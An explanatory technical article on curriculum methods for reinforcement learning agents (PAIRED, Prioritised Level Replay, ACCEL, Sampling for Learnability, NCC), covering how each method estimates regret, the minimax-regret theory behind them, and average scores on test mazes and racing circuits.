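# Evaluating curriculum-trained agents on their worst-performing environments

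## How curriculum methods choose training levels

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a way of training reinforcement learning agents in which an algorithm, rather than a person, chooses the situations the agent practises on. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in a simulated environment, collects numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The environment usually comes in many versions. For example, a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin may meet those objects in any arrangement, and a programmer who tries to list every arrangement worth practising will miss some. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the problem and gave it its usual form, in which the programmer states which features of the environment can vary and an algorithm chooses which variations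 to train on as the agent's abilities change.

The resulting sequence of training situations is a curriculum. It is meant to produce an agent that can handle both typical and hard cases. An average score can hide failures on the hard cases, since an agent that succeeds in 97 cases out of 100 may be unable to succeed in the other three.

### One agent in one maze

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a maze on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. A wall runs around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 cells inside. One cell holds the agent, another holds the goal, and some of the rest hold walls. Each complete arrangement is called a *level*.

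The agent is a neural network whose input is the direction it faces and the 7 × 7 block of cells in front of it, so most of the maze is out of view. At each step it turns left, turns right or moves forward. One attempt at a level is an *episode*, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 250 steps. Reaching the goal at step T earns a reward of 1 − T/250, so a 50-step solution earns 0.8. Failing earns 0.

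The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Researchers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ (0.995 per step in this maze) so that early success counts for more. With γ = 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the return in the maze is the final reward.

An agent can solve a level on one attempt and fail on the next, because its network outputs a probability for each action and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. The *success rate* p is the probability that an episode on the level ends at the goal. If the agent succeeds in seven of ten episodes, the estimate of p is 0.7, though the true value may differ.

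Training also involves chance. The *training seed* is a number that initializes the random number generator used to set the network's initial weights and make random draws during training. With a different seed, the same algorithm produces a different agent, sometimes a much worse one. Researchers therefore train several agents per method; Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained ten.

### The level space and the distribution over it

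The *level space* is the set of all levels that an environment allows. Papers usually write Θ for the space and θ for one level in it. For the maze, θ records the wall cells, the start and the goal. There are about 10³⁴ different mazes with exactly 25 inner walls, so training can visit only a tiny fraction of the level space.

Other papers use quite different level spaces. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes terrain for four-legged robots by a seed for the random bumps and eight numbers between 0 and 1, which set features such as slope, stair height and width, and gap width. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026), the space is a list of about 100,000 recorded traffic scenarios, and θ is a scenario's number on that list.

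A level is *solvable* if success on it is possible. Random walls can seal the goal off completely, and no agent should be penalized for failing such a level. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines a solvable level as one where some route leads to the goal. A path search can check this in a maze, but there is no equally simple check for terrain.

Training also needs a rule for drawing levels from the space. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) represents this rule as a probability distribution over levels, indexed by training iteration k. Under an adaptive curriculum, the distribution depends on the agent's history, so the levels drawn now determine what the agent learns and, through its results, which levels come next.

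Domain randomisation (DR) draws each training level from a fixed distribution, lets the agent play it, and then updates the agent. In the maze, it picks cells for the start, the goal and the walls at random. Koprulu and colleagues describe DR as assigning every level an equal, constant utility. Dennis and colleagues object that random walls rarely form corridors and rooms, and that the difficulty does not rise as the agent improves.

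Researchers still choose the fixed distribution, and their choices vary. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues allowed at most 25 inner walls in their main maze experiments, while Rutherford and colleagues allowed 60. Two studies that both report DR on mazes can therefore train agents on rather different levels.

### Regret

Dennis and colleagues explain that an algorithm that chooses levels to minimise the agent's return, an obvious alternative to drawing them at random, will drift towards impossible mazes, from which the agent learns nothing. The lowest possible return in the maze is 0, and the surest way to get it is to wall off the goal.

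Regret repairs this by comparing the agent with what was possible:

regret on θ = best achievable return on θ − the agent's return on θ

In a sealed maze, the best achievable return and the agent's average return are both 0, so the regret is 0. Suppose instead that the shortest route through a maze takes 50 steps, and the agent solves the maze half the time, in 100 steps. The best achievable return is 0.8. The agent earns 0.6 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, so its average return is 0.3 and the regret is 0.5.

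Regret also ranks failures on easier levels above failures on harder ones. Suppose the agent always fails on two mazes, one with a 20-step route and one with a 200-step route. Its regret is 0.92 on the first and only 0.2 on the second. Dennis and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a rule that chooses high-regret levels will choose the easiest levels the agent cannot yet solve and move on to harder ones later. But the agent fails just as completely on the long maze, and the low regret does not reflect that.

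The first term in regret, the best achievable return, is often hard to find. In a maze, a search for the shortest route is enough. For a walking robot or a car in traffic, someone would have to find the best possible behaviour separately for every level, which is harder than the training itself. Levels differ in the highest return they allow, so the agent's score alone is not enough to calculate regret. Practical methods therefore estimate regret, and they do so in quite different ways.

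### PAIRED: a generator and two agents

Dennis and colleagues introduced Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED) along with UED. PAIRED trains three networks at once. The *generator* builds levels, the *protagonist* is the agent that researchers want to keep, and the *antagonist* is a second agent that tries to solve the same levels, so that the protagonist can be compared with it.

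1. The generator places the start, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one cell at a time. A wall on an occupied cell has no effect, so a maze can end up with fewer.
2. Both agents play several episodes in the finished maze.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. A learning update pushes the generator and the antagonist to widen that gap and the protagonist to narrow it.

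Implementations vary at the last step. In the version Jiang, Dennis and colleagues describe, both agents maximise their own return, and only the generator trains on the gap between those returns.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.7 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the generator's reward is the gap between them, 0.5. If the maze is sealed, both agents get 0, so the generator also gets 0 and gains nothing from impossible mazes. But it also gets 0 for a solvable maze that neither agent solves. The gap equals the true regret only if the antagonist plays optimally.

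The generator is itself hard to train. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that it gets no reward until the whole maze is complete, after choices over more than 169 parameters. Both agents also keep changing, so a design that worked earlier may stop working. They also describe generators that settle on a narrow range of designs and stop exploring. Their remedies include behaviour cloning, in which one agent learns to copy the other's actions. In the UniBC variant only the protagonist copies, while in BiBC both agents copy each other. Another variant, PAIRED+Evo, replaces the learned generator with random edits to existing levels but still uses the gap between the two agents as its score.

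### Estimating regret with one agent

Other methods do without the antagonist and compare the agent's results with its own predictions. Alongside the rule for choosing actions, training normally fits a *value function*, which predicts the return still to come. Write Vₜ for that prediction at step t and rₜ for the reward. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

and it is positive when things go better than predicted. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the errors from each step to the end of the episode, sets negative totals to zero and averages over the T steps:

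Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is simpler. It replaces the outcome of the latest episode with Rmax, the highest return the agent has ever had on that level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (Rmax − Vₜ)

When γ and λ are 1, the intermediate predictions in the PVL formula cancel, so Aₜ is the return obtained from step t onwards minus the return predicted at step t. Suppose the value function predicts 0.3 throughout an episode. If the agent reaches the goal with a return of 0.8, PVL is 0.5. If it fails, every Aₜ is −0.3 and PVL is 0. With a highest past return of 0.8, MaxMC is 0.5 in both cases. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proposed MaxMC for roughly this reason. PVL depends on how well the current agent performs, which may be poorly, whereas the highest past return does not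 fall after a bad episode.

However, both estimates can miss high regret on a solvable level that the agent has never solved. If the value function has correctly learned to predict 0 there, MaxMC is 0 because Rmax is 0, and PVL is 0 because the return never exceeds the prediction. Neither estimate distinguishes the level from a sealed one, even though the true regret may be as high as 0.92, as in the 20-step maze.

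Rutherford and colleagues found that these regret estimates track the agent's success rate rather than its regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and they propose a new estimate called maximised negative advantage.

### Prioritised Level Replay and its robust variant

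Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) draws random levels, as DR does, instead of building them, but it stores the promising ones and returns to them. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed it to need only a label for each level and the ability to load that level again from the simulator.

At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses between a new level and an old one. For a new level, it draws one at random, lets the agent play it and computes a score. For an old level, it takes one from a stored list, the *buffer*, lets the agent play it again and updates its score. The original score resembles PVL but uses the absolute value of each Aₜ, so negative values count as much as positive ones. Later versions mostly use PVL or MaxMC.

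The probability of replaying a stored level mixes two considerations:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness)

For the score part, the algorithm sorts the buffer by score and gives the level at rank n a weight of (1/n) raised to the power 1/β, where β is the temperature. With three stored levels and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which gives probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%. With β = 0.3, as in the maze experiments of Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, the probabilities become 89%, 9% and 2%. The staleness part favours levels in proportion to the time since the agent last played them, because each score describes the agent as it was on that last visit and the agent has changed since. In those maze experiments, ρ was 0.3.

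The buffer holds a limited number of levels, 4,000 in the same experiments. Once it is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability, but only if the new level has a higher score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same mixture of rank and staleness.

Original PLR updates the agent after every episode, on both new and replayed levels. Robust PLR, often written PLR⊥, updates it only after episodes on replayed levels. The agent still plays new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. With a replay probability of one half, about half of all episodes therefore contribute nothing directly to learning. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues note that this change is counterintuitive. Their theoretical reason for it is that training on unselected random levels pulls the agent away from the policy that minimises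 its largest regret.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

PLR can only find mazes that are drawn at random. If useful mazes are rare among these, finding them takes a long time, and longer as the agent improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), which adds a step to the replay loop that makes small random changes to mazes.

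In the maze, ACCEL starts from empty rooms. It trains the agent on a stored level, then edits a copy of that level by adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited copy without learning from it. If the copy's estimated regret is high enough, ACCEL adds it to the buffer and may later pick it for training and further editing. Over many rounds, these small edits can turn an empty room into a complicated maze.

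ACCEL edits levels on the explicit assumption that similar levels should have similar regret. This is often true, but one extra wall can close the only corridor to the goal and take the regret from high to zero, so ACCEL scores each edited level before keeping it. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes one way to choose which levels to edit, a "hard" criterion that prefers levels with high regret minus return, where the agent has much to gain and currently gets little.

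ACCEL refers to several different procedures. The original scores levels with PVL and trains only on replayed levels. Rutherford and colleagues score levels with MaxMC and test versions with and without additional training on the random and edited levels. Gilewicz and colleagues edit terrain by shifting two of the eight numbers that define it by at most 0.1, and they also run variants with other scores.

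### Sampling for Learnability

Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which Rutherford and colleagues proposed, scores each level by its *learnability*, p(1 − p), instead of estimating regret. Here p is the agent's success rate on that level. The third column below gives the failure rate, 1 − p, which stands in for regret on a solvable level if only success and failure count.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Failure rate 1 − p |
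|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues justify the product by interpreting p as the chance that the agent has a successful episode to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is on that level.

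With the default settings, the algorithm draws 5,000 random levels and runs the current agent on each for 2,000 steps. It computes the agent's success rate p on each level and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p). For the next 50 updates, it trains the agent on batches of 256 levels, half from the kept set and half new random ones. It then rebuilds the set, because the agent's success rates have changed. The settings differ between environments. In the maze experiments, the algorithm drew 25,000 levels to keep 1,000 and rebuilt the set every 100 updates.

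SFL needs no value function to score levels, which removes one source of error, but it needs many extra episodes and applies only where an episode clearly succeeds or fails. Its estimates of success rates are also rough. In a maze with a limit of 250 steps, 2,000 steps may allow only eight failed episodes. An agent with a true success rate of 0.1 on a level would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and SFL would then score the level 0.

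The table's first row shows that a level the agent always fails gets the same learnability as one it has mastered or a sealed maze. SFL deliberately leaves levels the agent always fails out of its kept set, since an agent that never reaches the goal has little to learn from. The assumption is that practice on levels the agent solves about half the time will raise its success rate on the unsolved ones until they become learnable too.

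Gilewicz and colleagues use the name SFL for a version of robust PLR that scores levels by learnability and does not rebuild its set of levels from scratch.

### The claim about the worst levels

All of the adaptive methods are meant to produce agents that can handle hard cases. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues describe the ideal as an agent that can solve every solvable environment, a result that theory supports under strong conditions. Rutherford and colleagues say a central claim of UED is that its agents are robust to "worst-case (yet solvable) environments".

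The algorithms do not guarantee better performance on an agent's worst levels. PAIRED gives no credit for a maze that defeats both of its agents, PVL and MaxMC can be zero on a level the agent has never solved, and learnability is always zero there. The methods mostly train the agent on levels within its reach, so what it learns there has to carry over to the levels where it does worst. This can be tested by taking a large number of solvable levels and finding, for each trained agent, the ones on which it succeeds least often. If the learning carries over as claimed, agents from an adaptive curriculum should succeed on their worst levels more often than agents from domain randomisation do on theirs.

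## What theory promises about the worst level

The expectation that adaptive curricula will help on the worst levels comes largely from an argument in decision theory that Dennis and colleagues made when they introduced UED. If training selects levels by regret and reaches a stable end point, the agent's *policy* (the rule by which it chooses its actions) has the smallest maximum regret that any policy could have. How useful this guarantee is depends on whether regret is the right measure of "worst", because other measures can rank the same policies differently.

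### Two policies and three criteria

Suppose an environment has nine easy levels, one hard level and one unsolvable level. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average return on a level is the success rate, and the regret on a solvable level is the failure rate. Policy A always succeeds on the easy levels and succeeds half the time on the hard one. Policy B succeeds 80% of the time on each of the ten solvable levels.

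| | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each easy level | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Success rate on the hard level | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Success rate on the unsolvable level | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Worst return | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Worst regret | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
| Mean success on solvable levels | 0.95 | 0.8 | A |

Which policy is better depends on the criterion. A is the better choice for someone who expects solvable levels to turn up at random, since it fails 5% of the time against B's 20%, but B is better for someone who fears that the hard level will turn up every day. Worst return can't distinguish the two policies, because every policy gets 0 on the unsolvable level. Under conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst levels, the ranking depends on how many levels are included. B leads over the worst two solvable levels (0.8 against 0.75), and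 A leads over the worst three (0.83 against 0.8).

All three criteria are old rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown, and Dennis and colleagues match each one to a way of training. Domain randomisation follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely and maximises the mean. Training against an adversary that tries to minimise the agent's return follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule. PAIRED follows Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

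Dennis and colleagues support Savage's rule with their own example. Five policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on a fifth, and each fails on a different level. A sixth policy scores 75 everywhere. If 75 counts as a success, only the sixth policy always succeeds, but its mean score is 75 and the others' is 80. No reweighting of the levels gives the sixth policy the highest mean, because at least one of the five always averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the sixth policy because its regret is 25 on every level, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails.

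### The argument, premise by premise

The guarantee for PAIRED follows from these steps:

1. **Training is a zero-sum game.** One player chooses a policy and the other chooses levels. The second player's gain is the regret, and the first player loses the same amount. In PAIRED, the generator and the antagonist together count as the second player.
2. **The game reaches a Nash equilibrium.** This is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.
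3. **The generator and the antagonist respond optimally as a pair.** No other combination of level and antagonist policy would produce a larger gap over the protagonist.
4. **The minimax theorem applies.** In a finite zero-sum game in which players may randomise, an equilibrium strategy minimises the largest loss that the opponent can inflict. Here that loss is regret, so the protagonist has the smallest possible maximum regret.

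To see how such an equilibrium works, suppose the agent can choose only between the two policies above, A and B. If it plays A, the adversary does best by always choosing the hard level, where A's regret is 0.5, so the agent does better to switch to B. Against B, the adversary gets 0.2 on every solvable level, so it cannot gain by choosing differently. A's average regret is 0.5 times the fraction of the time the hard level comes up, so the agent would switch back to A only if that fraction were below 40%. B is therefore in equilibrium with any adversary that chooses the hard level at least 40% of the time and never chooses the unsolvable one.

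At this equilibrium, B still fails one time in five. Dennis and colleagues have a separate theorem about success, which requires stronger conditions. There must be a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. The gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must also exceed both the spread of rewards among successes and the spread among failures. Under these conditions, the policy that always succeeds has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, while any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap there. The minimax regret rule therefore cannot select a policy that fails on a solvable level. Mead and colleagues restate the guarantee with both qualifications, that the rewards meet these conditions and that training reaches equilibrium.

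The usual maze reward of 1 − T/250 does not meet these conditions, since a very late success is worth hardly more than a failure, while two successes can differ by almost 1. A policy that solves every maze but wastes 100 steps on some short ones has a maximum regret of 0.4. Minimax regret favours a policy that always takes the shortest route but gives up on mazes that need 200 steps or more, because its maximum regret is only 0.2. A policy that took the shortest route through every maze would beat both, but an agent that sees 49 cells at a time cannot always know that route in advance. A flat reward of 1 for any success would satisfy the condition on rewards.

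*SPADE* (2026) describes a game in which an environment designer sets tasks for a reasoning agent. It proves that regret is zero on every environment at any pure Nash equilibrium, where neither player randomises between strategies. The proof explicitly assumes that a single policy is optimal on all the environments.

Without the optimal joint response, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because the protagonist could copy the antagonist. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly.

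Jiang, Dennis and colleagues extended the guarantee to replay methods in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. They treat PLR as a game in which one level-chooser picks levels to maximise regret with probability p, and another draws them at random the rest of the time. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the agent's maximum regret at equilibrium exceeds the minimum possible by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p). For returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this margin is 1, the largest possible regret, so the bound rules nothing out. Robust PLR removes the margin by training only on replayed levels. But its guarantee still assumes a level-chooser that maximises true regret, whereas the algorithm samples from a limited buffer by estimated score and staleness.

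### What fails with neural networks and estimated regret

The minimax theorem works for a table of payoffs because a player can mix two policies by tossing a coin, and the expected result lies between theirs. But averaging the weights of two good neural networks may produce one that behaves worse than either. The agent's objective is therefore *nonconvex*, so a downhill search can stop at a point far from the best. PAIRED's generator is also a network, so it has the same problem.

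In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) object to the original construction. Dennis and colleagues analyse a finite table of deterministic policies, while PAIRED trains a randomising network by making small changes to its weights. When both players are networks, the minimax theorem no longer applies, and Monette and colleagues consider convergence to a Nash equilibrium unlikely. According to *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics for Solving Nonconvex Min-Max Problems* (2021), finding the global solution of such problems is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently.

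A different step of the argument fails when regret is estimated. A level-chooser that maximises PVL or MaxMC instead of true regret is playing a different game, and even at a perfect equilibrium of that game, it may not select a level with high true regret but a low estimate.

Small errors by the agent and the adversary add little to the agent's maximum regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the agent is within ε of its best response and the adversary is within δ of its own, the agent's maximum regret is at most ε + δ above the minimum. If the agent can observe the whole level, the minimum is 0, so its average regret is at most ε + δ under any distribution over the same level space. But δ is hard to measure, because a researcher would have to know the highest regret on any level, which is what the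 adversary is trying to find.

Their experiments show how large these errors can be. In one, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to run to the corner does well on most training levels and badly when the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere and tested the agents on such levels. With domain randomisation, the mouse reliably went for the cheese only once that share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough with all the regret-based methods. At lower shares, the adversary had fewer of these levels to find and replay, and performance fell for some of the methods.

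The quality of the regret estimate also mattered. ACCEL remained robust in all three environments, at every positive share tested, when the researchers computed the best achievable return exactly. But in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when they used the highest return seen so far instead. High returns on the rare levels were hard to reach by chance, so the estimates probably missed much of the regret there.

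### Regret that no policy can remove

Even with exact regret and a perfect equilibrium, an agent can do poorly on most levels. We can add two levels to the earlier example that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. The agent gets one choice. If it goes left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q on the first level and q on the second, so the larger of the two is at least 0.5. This regret is *irreducible*, meaning that no training can bring the larger value below 0.5.

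If A and B both guess evenly on the new levels, both have a maximum regret of 0.5, so the criterion used to choose B no longer distinguishes between them. Their maximum regret would still be 0.5 if they succeeded only half the time on each of the ten original solvable levels.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect on training *regret stagnation*. Its example uses T-shaped mazes with a hidden goal, where a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The best policy averages 0 on these, so its regret is 1. In ordinary mazes, success earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so an agent that fails on all of them has a regret of only 0.9. An ideal regret-maximising adversary will end up choosing only T-mazes, with the goal on each side half the time. The agent has nothing left to learn there and gets no practice on ordinary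 mazes, yet it satisfies minimax regret.

Their refinement, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, solves a series of games:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game and note which levels the adversary chooses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and solve the game again on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only where it is still free.
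4. Repeat until the adversaries have covered every level.

In the example with A and B, the adversary in the first game can choose the two identical-looking levels, which fixes the agent's behaviour on them as an even guess. In the next game, B does better than A because its maximum regret is 0.2 rather than 0.5. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves regret on the levels already chosen and never raises the maximum regret on the others. The result may still not be the best possible on the remaining levels, because the agent must keep its fixed behaviour on any level for as long as it looks like an earlier one.

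Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several buffers of levels. They compared it with robust PLR in environments built to contain irreducible regret, and gave both methods the exact regret. In one environment, the agent must pull the correct lever out of 64, and the adversary decides whether to reveal the answer. A correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and both are multiplied by 10 when the answer is hidden. Guessing on a hidden-answer level therefore has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret on a visible-answer level cannot exceed 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden-answer levels, and its agent failed even when the correct lever was shown. ReMiDi's agent solved all the visible-answer levels. On the hidden-answer levels, both agents succeeded about one time in 64, which is the best any agent can do.

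The same happened with four simulated robots. The adversary could replace their walking task with a demand for an arbitrary action that the robot could not observe. On the walking task, ReMiDi's mean returns ranged from 193 to 344 across the robots, while robust PLR's ranged from −50 to 126.

These tests show that stagnation can happen, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate regret estimates keep the adversary from settling on the irreducible levels. Their theorems hold only at equilibrium. The full procedure could need as many rounds as there are levels, though they suggest using a small number in practice, such as four.

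### NCC: a proof that training converges

Monette and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Instead of assuming an equilibrium, they change the game so that they can prove where training leads. Their method, nonconvex-concave optimisation for UED (NCC), replaces the level generator with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a finite buffer. Write x for the agent's network weights, yᵢ for the probability of level i and sᵢ(x) for the agent's regret on it. The problem is

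minₓ max_y [ Σᵢ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + αH(y) ], where H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

The first term is the average regret under the adversary's probabilities. H is the *entropy* of those probabilities, which is 0 when all the probability is on one level and highest when it is spread evenly. The constant α sets the weight given to entropy.

Suppose the buffer holds the original eleven levels and the agent plays policy A. Without the entropy term, the adversary's best response is to put all its probability on the hard level. With the term, the best response gives each level a probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/α), so the hard level gets 94% when α = 0.1 and 21% when α = 0.5. The term keeps some variety in the training levels, but its mathematical purpose is to give every policy exactly one best response, which changes smoothly with the policy.

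At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It samples a batch of training levels according to y.
2. It scores the current policy on every level in the buffer.
3. It changes x slightly to reduce the agent's expected regret on the batch.
4. It moves y by a larger step towards levels with high scores and adjusts the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Because the adversary moves faster, it stays close to its best response. The agent is then, in effect, going downhill on a single function Φ(x), the value of the bracket above when y is the best response to x. Lin, Jin and Jordan proved that such a scheme converges in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019), and Monette and colleagues show that UED can meet their conditions. Episodes and rewards must be bounded, the network must be smooth, and every action and every level must keep some minimum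 probability. Then, for any chosen ε > 0, the algorithm finds weights x* with

‖∇Φ(x*)‖ < ε within O(Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴)) steps.

Here Δ is the difference in Φ between the initial and optimal policies, and ℓ limits how sharply the slope can change. The theorem applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

The result is a *stationary* policy, meaning that the slope of Φ is almost zero, but Φ itself can still be large. The policy may be at a local minimum, or on a plateau where it fails almost everywhere. In a maze, an agent that reaches the goal once in a million episodes gets almost no gradient from its returns, so it can count as stationary while its regret is close to the maximum.

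The entropy term also makes Φ differ from the maximum regret. Ignoring the minimum probabilities, Φ can exceed the maximum regret in the buffer by up to α log N, where N is the number of levels. For NCC with regret in the maze, Monette and colleagues used 4,000 levels and α = 0.032, so the difference can be as large as 0.27, while returns cannot exceed 1. Even a policy that globally minimizes Φ could therefore have a maximum regret up to 0.27 above the lowest achievable.

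The objective excludes levels outside the buffer. If the hard level is missing, policy A has no regret on any level in the buffer and beats policy B, even though it fails half the time on the missing level. A buffer of 4,000 mazes leaves out almost all of the level space. The agent may well generalise from the buffer to the rest, but the theorem does not show this, so it would need a separate argument.

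The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem, because Monette and colleagues found that the conditions needed for the proof hurt performance and relaxed them. It can replace low-scoring levels in the buffer with new ones during training, which changes the objective as the agent learns. It uses a more elaborate training update and an adaptive step size. It can also score levels by learnability, which makes the game no longer zero-sum, because an agent that improves from a success rate of 0.1 to 0.5 also raises the adversary's score from 0.09 to 0.25. Monette and colleagues state that their convergence guarantee does not cover such scores.

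The NCC experiments on XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid-world tasks, set α to 0. This removes the entropy term the proof needs and makes the bound on the number of steps infinite, because α appears in its denominators. NCC's strong results on the worst maze levels also come from the practical version of the method, so they support it experimentally but do not follow from the theorem.

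## Evidence from average scores on fixed test sets

No theorem covers the curriculum algorithms as researchers run them, so the case for them depends on tests of trained agents. For years, in nearly all of these tests, researchers kept a small set of levels out of training, ran each trained agent on them without further training, and averaged the results. Papers call this *zero-shot transfer*.

### Mazes, racing circuits and rough ground

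The first UED results were average scores on fixed test sets. Dennis and colleagues reported that PAIRED agents did better in challenging new environments than agents trained with DR or against an adversary that minimises the agent's return.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* tested agents on seven maze environments. Five are fixed mazes designed by people, such as SixteenRooms and Labyrinth. The other two, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, generate a new maze for every attempt. Ten agents per method trained for 250 million steps, except that the PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion, and the score was the share of attempts that reached the goal. Across all the test mazes combined, robust PLR beat both DR and original PLR (p < 0.05) after equal numbers of learning updates. This comparison favors robust PLR because it leaves out the episodes used only to score levels. The lead over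 PAIRED was much clearer, with both versions of PLR overtaking it well before 250 million steps.

The same researchers also trained agents to drive a car from pixel images. The training tracks were smooth loops defined by up to 12 control points, and the test set was replicas of 20 official Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to describe with 12 points. The score was the average return. Robust PLR again beat original PLR (p < 0.001), this time with half as many updates. PAIRED did badly because its generator came to produce simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. REPAIRED, a version of PAIRED with replay buffers, did much better but still scored below DR, which trains on random tracks. Robust PLR's agents also tended to have higher minimum returns, which is early evidence about worst cases, though only on a small set of circuits.

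ACCEL's best-known result comes from BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The test set has six kinds of terrain: the standard course, a "hardcore" course and four that isolate stairs, pits, stumps or roughness. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL achieved close to 75% of optimal performance over 100 episodes on each, almost three times the score of PLR, the next best method. It suggests that much of the eight-parameter level space is useless for learning, which hurts methods that depend on randomly sampled levels.

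Mediratta and colleagues reused the mazes and circuits and noticed a bias in the earlier ACCEL tests, which ran episodes in parallel and so counted too many short ones. Suppose an agent solves a maze half the time, in 50 steps, and otherwise wanders until the 250-step limit. If ten copies of the maze run side by side and the test stops once ten episodes have finished, about eight of the ten will be successes, because a copy that succeeds starts another episode while the failing ones are still running. Mediratta and colleagues ran their episodes one after another instead. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for the same agent in the same maze.

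### Eight mazes in 2025

Hand-drawn mazes were still the main test when Mead and colleagues presented Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. DEGen trains a generator that builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in new cells as they come into view and before the agent moves again. The generator can therefore receive a reward for each part of the maze, whereas PAIRED's generator receives a single reward for the whole maze.

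Mead and colleagues combine DEGen with their new regret estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), which is high when an episode turns out worse than the value function predicted along the way. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.6 as the agent nears the goal, but the agent then runs out of time. Over the whole episode and without discounting, MNA at the first step is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, whereas PVL is 0. MNA can therefore identify levels where the agent fails after a promising start. But to avoid rewarding impossible levels, the researchers set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved, so MNA does not direct training to those levels.

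Eight agents per method attempted eight mazes from JaxUED, a shared code library. Three of the mazes are labyrinths, one of them a flipped copy of another. Averaging the published success rates separately for the labyrinths and the other five gives this table:

| Method | Three labyrinths | Five other mazes | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
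| PLR with MaxMC | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| SFL | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
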